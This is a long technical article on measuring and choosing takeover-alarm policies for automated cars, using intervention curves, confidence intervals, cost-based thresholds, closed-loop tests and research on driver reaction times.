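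Perfect records in medicine have the same weakness. A 2026 review, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, describes a smartwatch program that detected all 19 convulsive seizures in hospital and all ten in daily life. The exact 95 percent confidence intervals for its detection rate start at 82 percent in hospital and 69 percent in daily life. The daily-life figure is too optimistic, because all ten seizures came from three people, and a program that detects one seizure will probably detect the same person's next one.

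The more time a person drives, the more crashes a policy must also avert to rule out luck. *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) explains how Zechar and Jordan draw a line on the Molchan diagram that random alarms cross no more than 5 percent of the time. By the same binomial calculation, a policy tested on ten crashes must avert at least three if a person drives 8 percent of the time, six at 30 percent and nine at 50 percent. With only two crashes and a person in control 35 percent of the time, random takeovers would cover both crashes 12 percent of the time, so averting both is weak evidence of skill. *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* reports warnings that were active about 35 percent of the time and predicted seizures better than chance in 10 of 17 patients.

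### Resampling whole drives

A also has sampling error, because another ten drives would contain different takeovers. Analysts usually estimate this error with the bootstrap. They draw ten drives at random from the ten recorded, with repeats allowed, calculate A and P for that sample, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives an approximate confidence interval.

The analyst should draw whole drives rather than single time steps. Once a takeover begins, the next nine seconds are also under human control, so ten seconds of takeover are closer to one observation than to ten. In the example at the middle threshold, three drives have no human time, six have ten seconds and one has 20. The standard error of H from these ten totals is 2.0 percentage points, for an interval of roughly 4 to 12 percent. Treating the 1,000 seconds as independent would give a standard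 error of 0.9 points and an interval of 6 to 10 percent, which is less than half as wide.

Drives may also be related to each other. If a car covers the same route 20 times in one afternoon, the drives share the same weather, roadworks and low sun. It is then better to draw whole days or routes rather than single drives, for the same reason that ten seizures from three people provide less evidence than ten seizures from ten people.

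The bootstrap works badly for P when there are few crashes. At the loose threshold, the policy averts all four crashes, so every sample that contains a crash gives a P of 1 and the interval shrinks to a single point, while the exact interval starts at 40 percent. At the middle threshold, about a third of the samples leave out drive 4, which has the only missed crash, and also give a P of 1. P is undefined in the few samples that contain no crash. A sensible report would use the exact interval for P and the bootstrap for A until there are dozens of crashes. The exact interval requires the crashes to be independent, which is reasonable if each drive ends at its first failure and the drives are unrelated.

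### Choosing the threshold on other drives

All these intervals assume that the analyst fixed the threshold before looking at the test drives. Suppose an analyst instead lowers the threshold until the policy averts all four recorded crashes, then reports a P of 1. If the next crash is similar to those four, each of the five is equally likely to be the hardest to catch. The next crash has a one-in-five chance of needing an even lower threshold, so the expected P on new crashes is 0.8. With N recorded crashes, the expected P is N ÷ (N + 1), ignoring the dips that fixed-length takeovers can cause.

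Trying many scores on the same crashes is worse. A score without skill that uses 8 percent human time has a 3.4 percent chance of covering at least two of four crashes. If an analyst tries 20 unrelated scores of this kind, the chance that at least one of them covers two or more is about 50 percent.

Published results often involve a choice made using the test data. Ozdemir and Yildirim trained their classifier without the seizure it had to predict, but they appear to have picked their threshold of 0.25 from a curve drawn for all 87 test seizures. For each patient and existing method, Acharya and colleagues tried 12 combinations of models and kept the one with the largest area on the test recordings. If all 12 combinations had a true area of 0.35 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest measured area would average 0.43. The real combinations shared data, so the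 bias is probably smaller, but part of the reported improvement may come from the selection.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of drives and calculate P and A on another. *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows*, a 2026 review, recommends dividing recordings by patient or by date and keeping overlapping stretches of data on the same side of the split. For cars, that means keeping each drive, and preferably each route or day, on one side. Dividing by date also resembles real use, in which the operator sets a threshold from past drives and applies it to future ones.

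Splitting four crashes evenly leaves two for choosing the threshold and two for testing it, which is too few for either. Cross-validation makes better use of them. The analyst chooses a threshold on nine of the ten drives, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each drive has been left out once. This way, the analyst never tests a threshold on a crash that was used to choose it. Because the ten thresholds may differ slightly, the result describes the method of choosing a threshold rather than any single threshold. The estimate of P is still based on only four crashes.

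## Comparing policies and choosing a threshold

An operator choosing between two warning scores can draw an intervention curve for each from the same recorded drives, with the same credit and hand-back rules. If one curve is higher everywhere, the policy using that score prevents more failures for any amount of human time, so it is the better choice whatever crashes and human hours cost. With few recorded crashes, a single one can lift one curve above the other, so the gap needs a confidence interval.

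Often the curves cross. The table shows two invented policies, J and K, for the same car.

| Human fraction (H) | Autonomous fraction (A) | Failures J prevents | Failures K prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 40% | 20% |
| 5% | 95% | 55% | 45% |
| 10% | 90% | 65% | 70% |
| 20% | 80% | 72% | 88% |
| 40% | 60% | 80% | 97% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An operator can choose between the policies by fixing either the amount of human time available or P. With enough staff to drive 2 percent of the time, J is better because it prevents twice as many failures as K. If the goal is to prevent 70 percent of failures, K is better because it needs 10 percent human time, compared with about 17 percent for J.

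Between 5 and 10 percent human time, a mixture of J and K prevents more failures than either policy alone. If the operator picks at random before each drive, with equal chances of using J at its 5 percent setting and K at its 10 percent setting, H averages 7.5 percent and P averages 62.5 percent. At the same H, linear interpolation between the points in the table gives a P of 60 percent for J alone and 57.5 percent for K alone.

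Researchers who study classifiers that can decline to answer also compare methods at fixed settings. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the error rate when the system answers 80 and 90 percent of questions. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, simulate a malware detector that declines to classify the Android apps it is least sure of, up to a quota of 50 to 400 a month that reflects how many apps analysts can examine. At the start of each month, they set the threshold from the previous six months' scores. Because new malware can change the scores, they also measure how far the number of declined apps differs from the quota. Similarly, a threshold chosen so that a human drives 2 percent of the time in summer could require much more human driving in winter.

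### What the whole area hides

The part of the curve near full autonomy usually matters most, because few operators would pay for a self-driving system if people still drove 40 percent of the time.

With H on the horizontal axis and straight lines between the points, the area under the whole curve is 0.81 for J and 0.90 for K. As in the ten drives, most of the area comes from settings where a person drives a large share of the time; here, about two-thirds of each area comes from settings where that share is more than 40 percent. Over the first 5 percent of human time, J prevents an average of 36.5 percent of failures and K prevents 23.5 percent, so an operator with a small staff who chose the policy with the larger total area would choose the wrong one.

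*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same problem in classifiers. A method that does better when the classifier answers 50 to 70 percent of cases but worse at 80 percent can still have the better area. One of the paper's experiments with dropout uncertainty showed this pattern.

A partial area, covering only the useful range of H, avoids the problem if the analyst states the range. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a study that had not stated its range. One of that study's results suggested that the area stopped at 73.7 percent of cases answered. But a perfect ranking would then have scored about 0.01, and the study reported 0.068 for a perfect ranking.

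An analyst can weight the range instead of cutting it off sharply. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that the area under a ROC curve is based on the average of the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate over all thresholds, weighted by how the scores are distributed. The paper proposes putting the weight on thresholds where the decision-maker might act. An operator who expects to need a human 1 to 5 percent of the time could similarly weight only that part of the intervention curve.

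### The criticism of AURC

Selective prediction uses a similar measure called AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. Traub and colleagues argued in 2024 that AURC gives far too much weight to errors the classifier makes with high confidence. If the most confident answer is wrong, the error rate is 100 percent when the classifier answers only that case and 50 percent when it answers two, so one mistake raises the whole left end of the curve.

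Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the exact weight. If G is the share of cases with lower confidence, an error counts toward AURC with weight

−ln(1 − G)

Traub and colleagues instead propose AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk curve. It weights each error by G, the share of coverage levels at which the error goes undetected.

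| Share of cases with lower confidence (G) | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

An error near the top of the ranking counts ten times as much as one in the middle under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC.

For a classifier with accuracy a, where AUROC measures how well its confidence separates wrong answers from correct ones, Traub and colleagues give

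AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

AUGRC is half the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, either both are errors or only one is an error and it has the higher confidence. When each second of the ten recorded drives is a separate case, 4 percent of seconds are positive and the area under the ROC curve is 0.74, so AUGRC is 0.011. A score that ranked the seconds perfectly would have an AUGRC of 0.0008, and a random score would have an AUGRC of 0.02.

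Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six image datasets. In one comparison, AURC rated a method as better even though it was less accurate and ranked its errors worse. The other method made 446 errors, but four of them, made with very high confidence, caused the first peaks in its risk curve. The images behind those four errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may also magnify labelling mistakes.

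Researchers still use AURC. Herzog and colleagues judge malware detectors by excess AURC, the amount by which a method's AURC exceeds that of a perfect ranking. Traub and colleagues had already criticised excess AURC because it inherits AURC's problems. Zhou and colleagues report the criticism of AURC without answering it, and show that training a network to reduce AURC directly works well.

AURC is poorly suited to cars because confident errors raise it mainly at low coverage, where a person does nearly all the driving. AUGRC doesn't solve the operator's problem either. When each time step is decided separately, AUGRC equals the share of positive steps multiplied by one minus the area under the intervention curve, so it would also rank K above J. Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for developing and benchmarking methods, and they suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverage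 levels are irrelevant.

### Setting the threshold from costs

If an operator can put a cost on failures and on human time, the curve gives the best threshold. Let λ be the number of failures per hour when nobody takes over, C_F the cost of a failure, and C_H the cost of an hour of human control. The average cost per hour of operation is

cost = λ·C_F·(1 − P) + C_H·H

A little more human time raises the second term and, if it prevents failures, lowers the first. The cost is lowest where the two changes cancel:

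dP/dH = C_H ÷ (λ·C_F)

Suppose that without takeovers the car would crash once every 100 hours (λ = 0.01), a crash costs $50,000, and human control costs $50 an hour. Crashes would then cost $500 an hour. Each extra percentage point of human time costs $0.50 an hour, and each extra percentage point of failures prevented saves $5 an hour. The required slope is 50 ÷ 500 = 0.1, so the operator should add human time as long as each extra percentage point prevents at least 0.1 percentage points of failures.

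The next table gives the hourly cost for the ten recorded drives at this crash rate and two lower ones. H is the same at all three rates in the table, although it would fall slightly if fewer drives crashed.

| Threshold | H | P | One crash in 100 hours | One in 2,000 hours | One in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeovers | 0.00 | 0.00 | $500.00 | $25.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.9 (strict) | 0.02 | 0.25 | $376.00 | $19.75 | **$4.75** |
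| 0.6 (middle) | 0.08 | 0.75 | $129.00 | **$10.25** | $5.25 |
| 0.3 (loose) | 0.30 | 1.00 | **$15.00** | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Person drives throughout | 1.00 | 1.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one prevents 1.1 percentage points of crashes for each percentage point of human time. That is well above the 0.1 required if the car crashes once in 100 hours, but below the 2 required if it crashes once in 2,000 hours. As the car gets safer, the best threshold moves toward full autonomy.

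Costs can also determine which policy to choose when their curves cross. At one crash in 2,000 hours, K's lowest cost is $12.50 an hour, at 10 percent human time, while J costs at least $13.75. At one crash in 10,000 hours, J costs $4 an hour at 2 percent human time, while every setting of K in the table costs at least $5, which is the cost with no takeovers.

When each moment is decided separately, the slope is the crash rate during the added human time divided by the average crash rate, λ. Under the rule, a person should then have control whenever the expected crash rate is at least C_H ÷ C_F, which in this example is one crash in 1,000 hours. This is Molchan's rule for earthquake alarms, and its threshold does not depend on λ. A safer car needs less human time because fewer moments reach that level of risk.

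A measured curve rises in jumps and may dip, so calculating the cost at every threshold is safer than looking for the point where the curve has a particular slope. If interruptions also matter, the operator can add a penalty for each takeover.

The formula also gives every failure the same cost. Suppose nine of ten crashes are scrapes costing $2,000 each and the tenth costs $482,000, for an average of $50,000. A policy that averts only the nine scrapes has a P of 0.9 but leaves 96 percent of the cost. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models whose errors have different costs, proves a similar result for AURC. Two systems can have the same error rate at every coverage level and still differ in the total cost of their errors, and AURC can rank the one with the lower utility higher. Adding up the costs of the averted crashes corrects this, although one severe crash can account for most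 of the total.

### Objections to pricing injuries

Many people would object to putting an injury and a driver's wages in the same sum. Compensation may not make up for a lost leg, and the pedestrian who bears the risk doesn't share in the savings on staff. The dollar value placed on an injury is also uncertain, and a company that chooses its own figure has a reason to set it low.

But an operator who refuses to put a price on a crash still has to choose a threshold, and that choice implies a price. At a rate of one crash in 100 hours, moving from the middle threshold to the loose one would avert 2.5 more crashes per 1,000 hours but require 220 more hours of human driving. That would cost $11,000, or $4,400 per crash averted. An operator who stays at the middle threshold is declining to pay $4,400 to avert a crash. Stating the price openly at least lets other people challenge it.

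The alternative is a fixed safety limit. The operator, or a regulator, sets the highest acceptable rate of remaining failures, and the best policy is the one that meets it with the least human time. If the limit is M failures per hour, the policy needs

P ≥ 1 − M ÷ λ

With λ at 0.01 and a limit of two crashes per 1,000 hours, P must be at least 0.8. The middle threshold falls just short, but using the loose threshold on a random fifth of drives would raise P to 0.80, with an H of 0.124.

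*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) compares methods for identifying molecules in this way. It sets a target error rate and a confidence level, uses an algorithm to find a threshold that meets both, and compares how many cases each method still answers. The equivalent for cars is to compare A among policies that meet the same safety limit. Showing that a policy meets the limit may take many recorded crashes.

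Somebody still has to choose the limit, and a stricter one takes more human time. A limit also gives the operator no reason to prevent more crashes when that would be cheap. In the example, the mixture leaves two crashes per 1,000 hours, and using the loose threshold on every drive would prevent both for $4,400 each. An operator could treat the limit as a minimum standard and use the cost formula to decide whether to go beyond it.

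Some limits cannot be met at any threshold. If the same share of crashes were unavoidable here as in the simulations by Nishiyama and colleagues (134 of 511), P could not exceed 0.74, and at least 2.6 crashes per 1,000 hours would remain however much of the driving people did. *One Score, Two Decisions* recommends a similar check before comparing confidence scores. On very rare diseases, the best of eight small language models put the correct diagnosis first in 4.6 percent of cases. Even if a perfect confidence score selected a tenth of the cases, the model would be right in at most 46 percent of them, so a target of 50 percent would require a better model.

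### A better curve on a more dangerous machine

P and A describe how well a policy uses human time, but they don't measure how often the machine fails. Suppose car X would crash 10 times in 1,000 hours without takeovers, and its policy prevents 80 percent of those crashes at an A of 90 percent. Car Y would crash twice in the same number of hours without takeovers, and its policy prevents 40 percent of those crashes at the same A. Car X's policy prevents a larger share of crashes, but car X would still crash 2 times per 1,000 hours, compared with an average of 1.2 for car Y.

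| | Car X | Car Y |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 1,000 hours without takeovers | 10 | 2 |
| Autonomous fraction (A) | 90% | 90% |
| Prevented fraction (P) | 80% | 40% |
| Crashes per 1,000 hours that remain | 2 | 1.2 |

X has the better point on the intervention plot but 67 percent more crashes than Y. X's policy would have to prevent 88 percent of the crashes X would have on its own to match Y. Without human help, Y has two crashes per 1,000 hours, the same rate as X with a person driving a tenth of the time.

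Improving a car can make its curve worse. Suppose X's engineers fix the faults behind five of the eight crashes that takeovers used to avert. The car would now crash five times without takeovers, and takeovers avert three of those crashes, so P falls from 80 to 60 percent. Two crashes still happen, as before, but the car depends less on human help. The faults that are easiest to predict may be the easiest to fix, so P could often fall as cars improve.

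Analysts must therefore report the absolute failure rate with the curve, measured on the same kind of roads for every car. They can also build the rate into the plot by replacing P with λ(1 − P), the remaining failures per hour. X's curve would then start at 10 crashes per 1,000 hours and Y's at 2, and the lower curve would belong to the safer car. AURC is also hard to compare across systems, because its value depends on how often each system errs overall. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* therefore compares AURC values only within one system.

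### Choosing the driving mode by expected utility

Expected utility can also guide each handover without a curve. In *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021) simulated a car that forecast the road and the driver's attention over the next five steps. When the car predicted danger, it compared the expected utility of driving itself with that of handing over, and requested a takeover if handing over had the higher value.

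The road was a single lane of cells, some with rocks or puddles. Hitting a rock scored −100 and skidding scored −10. Each cell scored between 0 and 0.5 depending on speed, plus 0.1 if the car drove itself. At equal speeds, handing a cell to the driver was therefore worthwhile if it reduced the chance of hitting a rock by more than 0.1 ÷ 100, or one in a thousand. But an attentive driver could also go faster than the car. On a clear road, the driver scored 0.5 per cell at top speed and the car scored 0.4 at its top speed, including the bonus, so higher utility didn't always mean greater safety.

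In 1,000 simulated trips of 1,000 cells each, every crash happened while a distracted human was driving. The car refused to hand over control only if it estimated the chance of distraction at above 90 percent. In a second experiment, the team made takeovers harder to trigger and returned control to the car at an estimated 50 percent chance of distraction, instead of 75 percent. Humans drove less, and crashes and skids fell substantially.

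These results depend on the simulation's design and don't show that real cars are safer than distracted people. The team set the car to notice rocks three cells ahead and react at once, and a distracted driver to notice them two cells ahead and react one step late. The team also set the alarm thresholds by hand and left optimising them to future work.

Ríos Insua and colleagues acknowledge that the utility function contains a moral choice, such as whether to maximise everyone's welfare or the driver's own chance of survival. They suggest developing a set of standard functions that designers, owners and policymakers could choose from.

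In this simulation, more human driving meant more crashes, a possibility that the cost formula ignores. If takeovers cause κ crashes per hour, the formula becomes

cost = C_F·(λ·(1 − P) + κ) + C_H·H

When κ rises with H, the best threshold calls for less human time than the original formula suggests.

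## Whether the takeover would have averted the failure

An analyst using replay gives a policy credit for takeovers that never happened, assuming that human control at the right moment would have prevented the crash and left the rest of the drive unchanged.

Both parts of this assumption can be wrong. A driver may brake too late, or swerve into the next lane and hit something else. Even if the driver prevents the crash, the car continues onto road that the recording doesn't cover, and it may crash there.

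A closed-loop test avoids the assumption because the takeovers really happen, at least in a simulator. If F₀ drives crash without takeovers, and F₁ crash with them in the same number of comparable drives, then

net P = 1 − F₁ ÷ F₀

Suppose 40 of 1,000 drives crash without takeovers and 10 of another 1,000 crash with them. Net P is 1 − 10 ÷ 40, or 0.75. It includes crashes that the takeovers cause, so it falls below zero if takeovers cause more crashes than they prevent.

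Net P is less precise than P in replay because chance affects both counts. In this example, the approximate 95 percent confidence interval for net P is 50 to 87 percent, whereas averting 30 of 40 recorded crashes gives an interval of 59 to 87 percent.

### The share warned and the share rescued

Replay can still supply half of the answer. Let w be the share of crashes for which a takeover begins in time and lasts long enough, and s the share of those crashes that the person then avoids. If only these takeovers prevent crashes,

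P = w × s

If a policy calls a person in time for 90 percent of crashes (w) and the person avoids 80 percent of those (s), the share of crashes prevented (P) is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 percent. Replay measures w but assumes that s is 1.

If s were 0.8 at every threshold, the correction would lower every point on the intervention curve by a fifth, and the ranking of policies would stay the same. But s can change with the threshold. A lower threshold often triggers the alarm earlier, which gives the person more time. It also adds crashes with low warning scores, which may be harder or easier to avoid than the rest. It causes more false alarms too, and a person who has answered many may respond slowly to the next alarm.

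In the ten recorded drives, false alarms rise from 3.6 an hour at the strict threshold to 18 at the middle one and 94 at the loose one. The next table is based on the assumption that false alarms make the person less reliable. The values of s are invented, and the costs are for a car that would crash once in 100 hours, with each crash costing $50,000 and each hour of human control costing $50.

| Threshold | w (P in replay) | s | P | Hourly cost in replay | Hourly cost with s |
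|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (strict) | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 | $376 | $382 |
| 0.6 (middle) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.64 | $129 | $185 |
| 0.3 (loose) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | $15 | $215 |

In replay, the loose threshold performs best by far, but once s is included, it prevents fewer crashes than the middle threshold and uses almost four times as much human time. It would be the better choice only if the person avoided more than about 66 percent of crashes despite the false alarms.

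### Stopping a simulated car when it is uncertain

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) reports a closed-loop test in the driving simulator CARLA. The car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle on a single road. It used a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Drawing several sets of weights from these distributions gives several steering decisions for the same image.

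The warning score was the share of draws that agreed closely with the chosen steering angle. If half the draws steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, their average steers straight into it, but the score is low because few draws are close to that average.

When agreement fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. Below 0.6, it braked to a stop and told the operator to take control. If agreement was high enough but mutual information exceeded 0.45, the car only slowed down.

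In unfamiliar conditions, the probability of a safe run rose from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of error of 0.05. In the conditions the network had trained on, the car was safe in every run without any takeover requests, so the warnings did not reduce autonomy there. The team's formula requires 738 runs per condition for a margin of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence.

A rise from 0.00 to 0.90 corresponds to a net P of 0.90, but the car braked by itself, with no human involved. Stopping is always a good response to a stationary obstacle on an otherwise empty road. A driver who takes over while overtaking faces a harder decision. The team also chose its thresholds after seeing how uncertainty changed in earlier runs towards the obstacle, so the same thresholds might do worse on other roads.

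The experiment does show that uncertainty can trigger a stop early enough to matter, which replay can't establish. Michelmore and colleagues also point out that what a car sees at any moment depends on its earlier decisions, so recordings of one driving program may contain situations that another would rarely get into. An intervention curve drawn from a car's old software may therefore not hold after an update.

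### When an expert takes over and the car still crashes

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) checked whether an expert's plan would have prevented collisions in the last moments before they happened. They let SimLingo, a camera-based driving network, drive in the CARLA simulator until it hit something. For each video frame before the collision, they used an expert program, PDM-Lite, to plan what to do from that position, then calculated where the car and the surrounding traffic would go. PDM-Lite receives the exact position and speed of everything nearby from the simulator.

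| Frames scored | Number of frames | Expert's plan leads to a predicted collision |
|---|---|---|
| Last second before the collision | 5,568 | 43.2% |
| Last two seconds before the collision | 9,565 | 29.6% |
| Two seconds after the expert took over | 20,845 | 0.47% |

The frames in the top row should also be part of the middle row. If the team scored both rows the same way, subtracting the top row from the middle row leaves 3,997 frames between one and two seconds before the collision, of which about 11 percent still led to a collision. One extra second therefore raised the share of frames with a safe plan from 57 to about 89 percent. In the bottom row's test, the expert took over only after a collision, so the 0.47 percent describes how safely it drove afterwards and is not evidence of successful rescues.

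Zhong and colleagues suggest that some plans failed because the expert had too few options. It followed a fixed route and responded to danger mainly by braking. In one example, the car was changing lanes into slow traffic and full braking didn't prevent a collision, but an improved expert that could also shift sideways avoided it. They also suggest that some plans failed because they began too late.

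The remaining cause they give is that the expert received information about vehicles outside the network's field of view. That is a problem for training, because the network can't learn to react to vehicles it can't see. But it is a less convincing explanation for a failed rescue, since knowing about more vehicles should help the expert avoid them.

The team then designed a trigger that waits until braking alone is no longer enough and searches for a sideways shift of up to 3 metres that would still avoid the collision. This puts the takeover close to what they call the point of no return, the last moment when a collision-free plan exists. Even so, about 38 percent of the data they kept from these takeovers came from cases where the search found no such plan and the expert could only brake. A trigger that waits this long is useful for teaching a network how to recover, but it would be poorly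 suited to calling a person.

The predictions assume that other vehicles continue as they were, although a real driver might brake or move over. As with the intersection crashes that Nishiyama and colleagues rewound by two seconds, the search can miss a way to avoid a collision, but a person who needs two seconds to react could not have used it.

Some takeover datasets contain almost no failed rescues by design. *TakeAD*, which also used PDM-Lite as its expert, removed takeovers in which the expert collided, left its route or got stuck. This makes sense for training data, because a network shouldn't learn to imitate a crash. But an estimate of s from the remaining takeovers would be close to 1.

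### Takeovers by drivers on real roads

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses real takeovers from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Whenever a driver or safety tester took control, the car saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. After removing faulty recordings, the team had 11,162 takeovers. Navigation accounted for 35.8 percent of the problems behind them, lane changes for 33.5 percent and avoiding obstacles for 22.3 percent. Many of the takeovers therefore had little to do with an imminent crash.

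The team assumed that drivers often take over too late or unnecessarily. A network that imitates them may learn to react late, or to give up a manoeuvre that was fine. The team therefore created alternatives to each recorded drive. Some made the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others came from the network's own plans. A second network scored the alternatives, and the best one replaced the recorded drive as the training target if its score was clearly higher. This happened for about a third of the moments in the six seconds before a takeover.

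The team then tested the retrained networks on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other recordings.

| Training | Scenes passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 416 | 70.9% |
| Imitating the drivers directly | 442 | 75.3% |
| Imitating the corrected targets | 479 | 81.6% |

Imitating the drivers helped, so their takeovers contained useful corrections. But it also slightly reduced the number of scenes the network passed when another vehicle cut in, from 213 to 208 of 245. The larger gain from corrected targets fits the premise that drivers' timing was often poor. This evidence is indirect because Ren and colleagues didn't measure how many takeovers were late or unnecessary, and some of the gain came from the network's own alternative plans.

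Their test is closed-loop for the car but not for the traffic. The simulator updates the camera images and laser scans as the car moves, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the vehicle behind won't slow down for it. A test that researchers call closed-loop can therefore still rely on part of replay's assumption. This affects rescues in particular, because other drivers often help to avoid a crash.

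### How long people take to respond

The credit rule uses a single reaction time, such as two seconds, to find the latest useful takeover, but real drivers' reaction times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who may look away from the road until the car asks them to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10 percent.

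In one analysis of 520 cases, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In reports from four companies testing cars on public roads, the mean across 1,143 takeovers was 1.14 seconds. Test drivers are usually trained and already watching the road, so the lower figure may not apply to someone reading or watching a film.

Takeover times also usually have a long right tail, so some drivers need much longer than the mean. In a study by Körber and colleagues included in the review, young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds, even though they had nothing else to do.

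Suppose those times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape with a long right tail. In the ten recorded drives, the crash comes at second 100, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour needs to start braking about one second earlier. The next table gives the share of such drivers who would act in time.

| Takeover begins | Time to respond | Credit in replay | Drivers who would act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
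| Second 91 | 8 seconds | 1 | 99.7% |
| Second 95 | 4 seconds | 1 | 71% |
| Second 97 | 2 seconds | 1 | 6% |

Replay counts each of the three takeovers as a prevented crash, although these drivers would rarely prevent one by taking over at second 97. An analyst can instead credit each takeover with the share in the last column and average over all crashes, counting zero for any crash without a timely takeover. At the middle threshold, three of the four crashes have a takeover at second 91, so P stays at 0.75. If those three takeovers began at second 95, P would fall to 0.53.

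The 6 percent is probably too low, because the drivers in that study had seven seconds and people respond faster when they have less time. The review also includes an experiment by Wu and colleagues that varied the time budget, which is the time between the request and the point where the car could no longer continue safely.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
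| 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

Drivers used some of the extra time but kept most of it as a margin. They need that margin to finish the manoeuvre after they first press the brake. One study in the review found that drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a chosen rate. Liang and colleagues calculated that, across the studies that recommended a time budget, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the margin averaged 6.00 seconds.

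One proposal is that takeover quality follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time improves the result up to a peak, after which quality slowly declines. The decline is mostly in comfort and efficiency, while safety stays high. The proposal is based on the studies as a group, and nobody has yet measured the curve's exact shape.

Very early requests can still be dangerous. A driver who looks up and sees no problem may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Early alarms can therefore give a policy a high w in replay but a lower s. Giving the reason for the alarm, such as roadworks 300 metres ahead, might help by telling the driver what to expect.

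### Failures without an alarm

A person who is watching the road may prevent a crash even when the warning score misses it. If u is the share of unwarned crashes that the person notices and avoids, the prevented fraction becomes

P = w × s + (1 − w) × u

With w at 0.9, s at 0.8 and u at 0.5, P rises from 0.72 to 0.77. This extra protection requires someone to watch all the time, which A doesn't measure.

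*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people notice such failures. Twenty participants sat in a driving simulator while a car steered itself around a bend at about 18 miles an hour. In each of 192 trials per person, a steering error made the car start to drift without any alert. Participants had to keep the car on the road, and they took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In half of the trials, they also had to listen for particular letters in a stream of spoken ones.

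The most severe errors would have taken the car out of its lane in just over two seconds, and the slightest in almost 20 seconds. Participants always took control before the car left the lane. After they took over, the car left the road in only nine trials (0.25 percent).

They also responded later when the danger was less urgent. Without the listening task, the average time left when they took control was

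time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at the start of the failure

all in seconds. With two seconds available, drivers took about 0.95 seconds and had 1.05 left. With six seconds available, they took about 3.5 seconds and had 2.5 left. Drivers thus used almost two-thirds of any extra time before taking control.

Mole and colleagues used their measurements to predict how often new drivers would fail to take over in time, counting any takeover with less than half a second left as too late. With two seconds available, they predicted that the car would leave its lane in 1.3 percent of failures, or 4.4 percent when drivers were also doing the listening task. Most of the variation came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, so choosing only fast drivers would remove only part of the risk.

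These results are close to a best case, as the team acknowledges. Participants had no traffic to deal with, kept their hands on the wheel and expected a failure in every trial. Other research suggests that people who don't expect a takeover respond about a second later. With that extra second, the model predicts that more than 75 percent of failures would end outside the lane on two typical British bends, one on a rural road and one on a motorway. A one-second delay could therefore reduce the share of failures that a watching driver corrects from almost all to less than a quarter.

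### Attention when failures are rare

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies self-driving car safety, argues that supervisors become less reliable as failures become rarer. After hours without incident, they have little to do and good reason to trust the car, so their attention drifts. Better software can therefore make them less likely to catch the failures that remain.

If this effect is strong enough, a better car could crash more often. The next table uses invented figures.

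| Crashes per 1,000 hours without takeovers | Share the person prevents | Crashes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.4 |

On its own, the car with two crashes per 1,000 hours is five times as safe as the one with ten, but it crashes more often under supervision. The safest car has the fewest crashes even if its supervisor is asleep. In this example, the car of intermediate reliability is the most dangerous because it drives well enough that its supervisor pays less attention, but not well enough to drive unsupervised.

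Laboratory research suggests that people miss rare events more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Searching still images differs from watching a road, and crashes are much rarer than even the rarest targets in that comparison.

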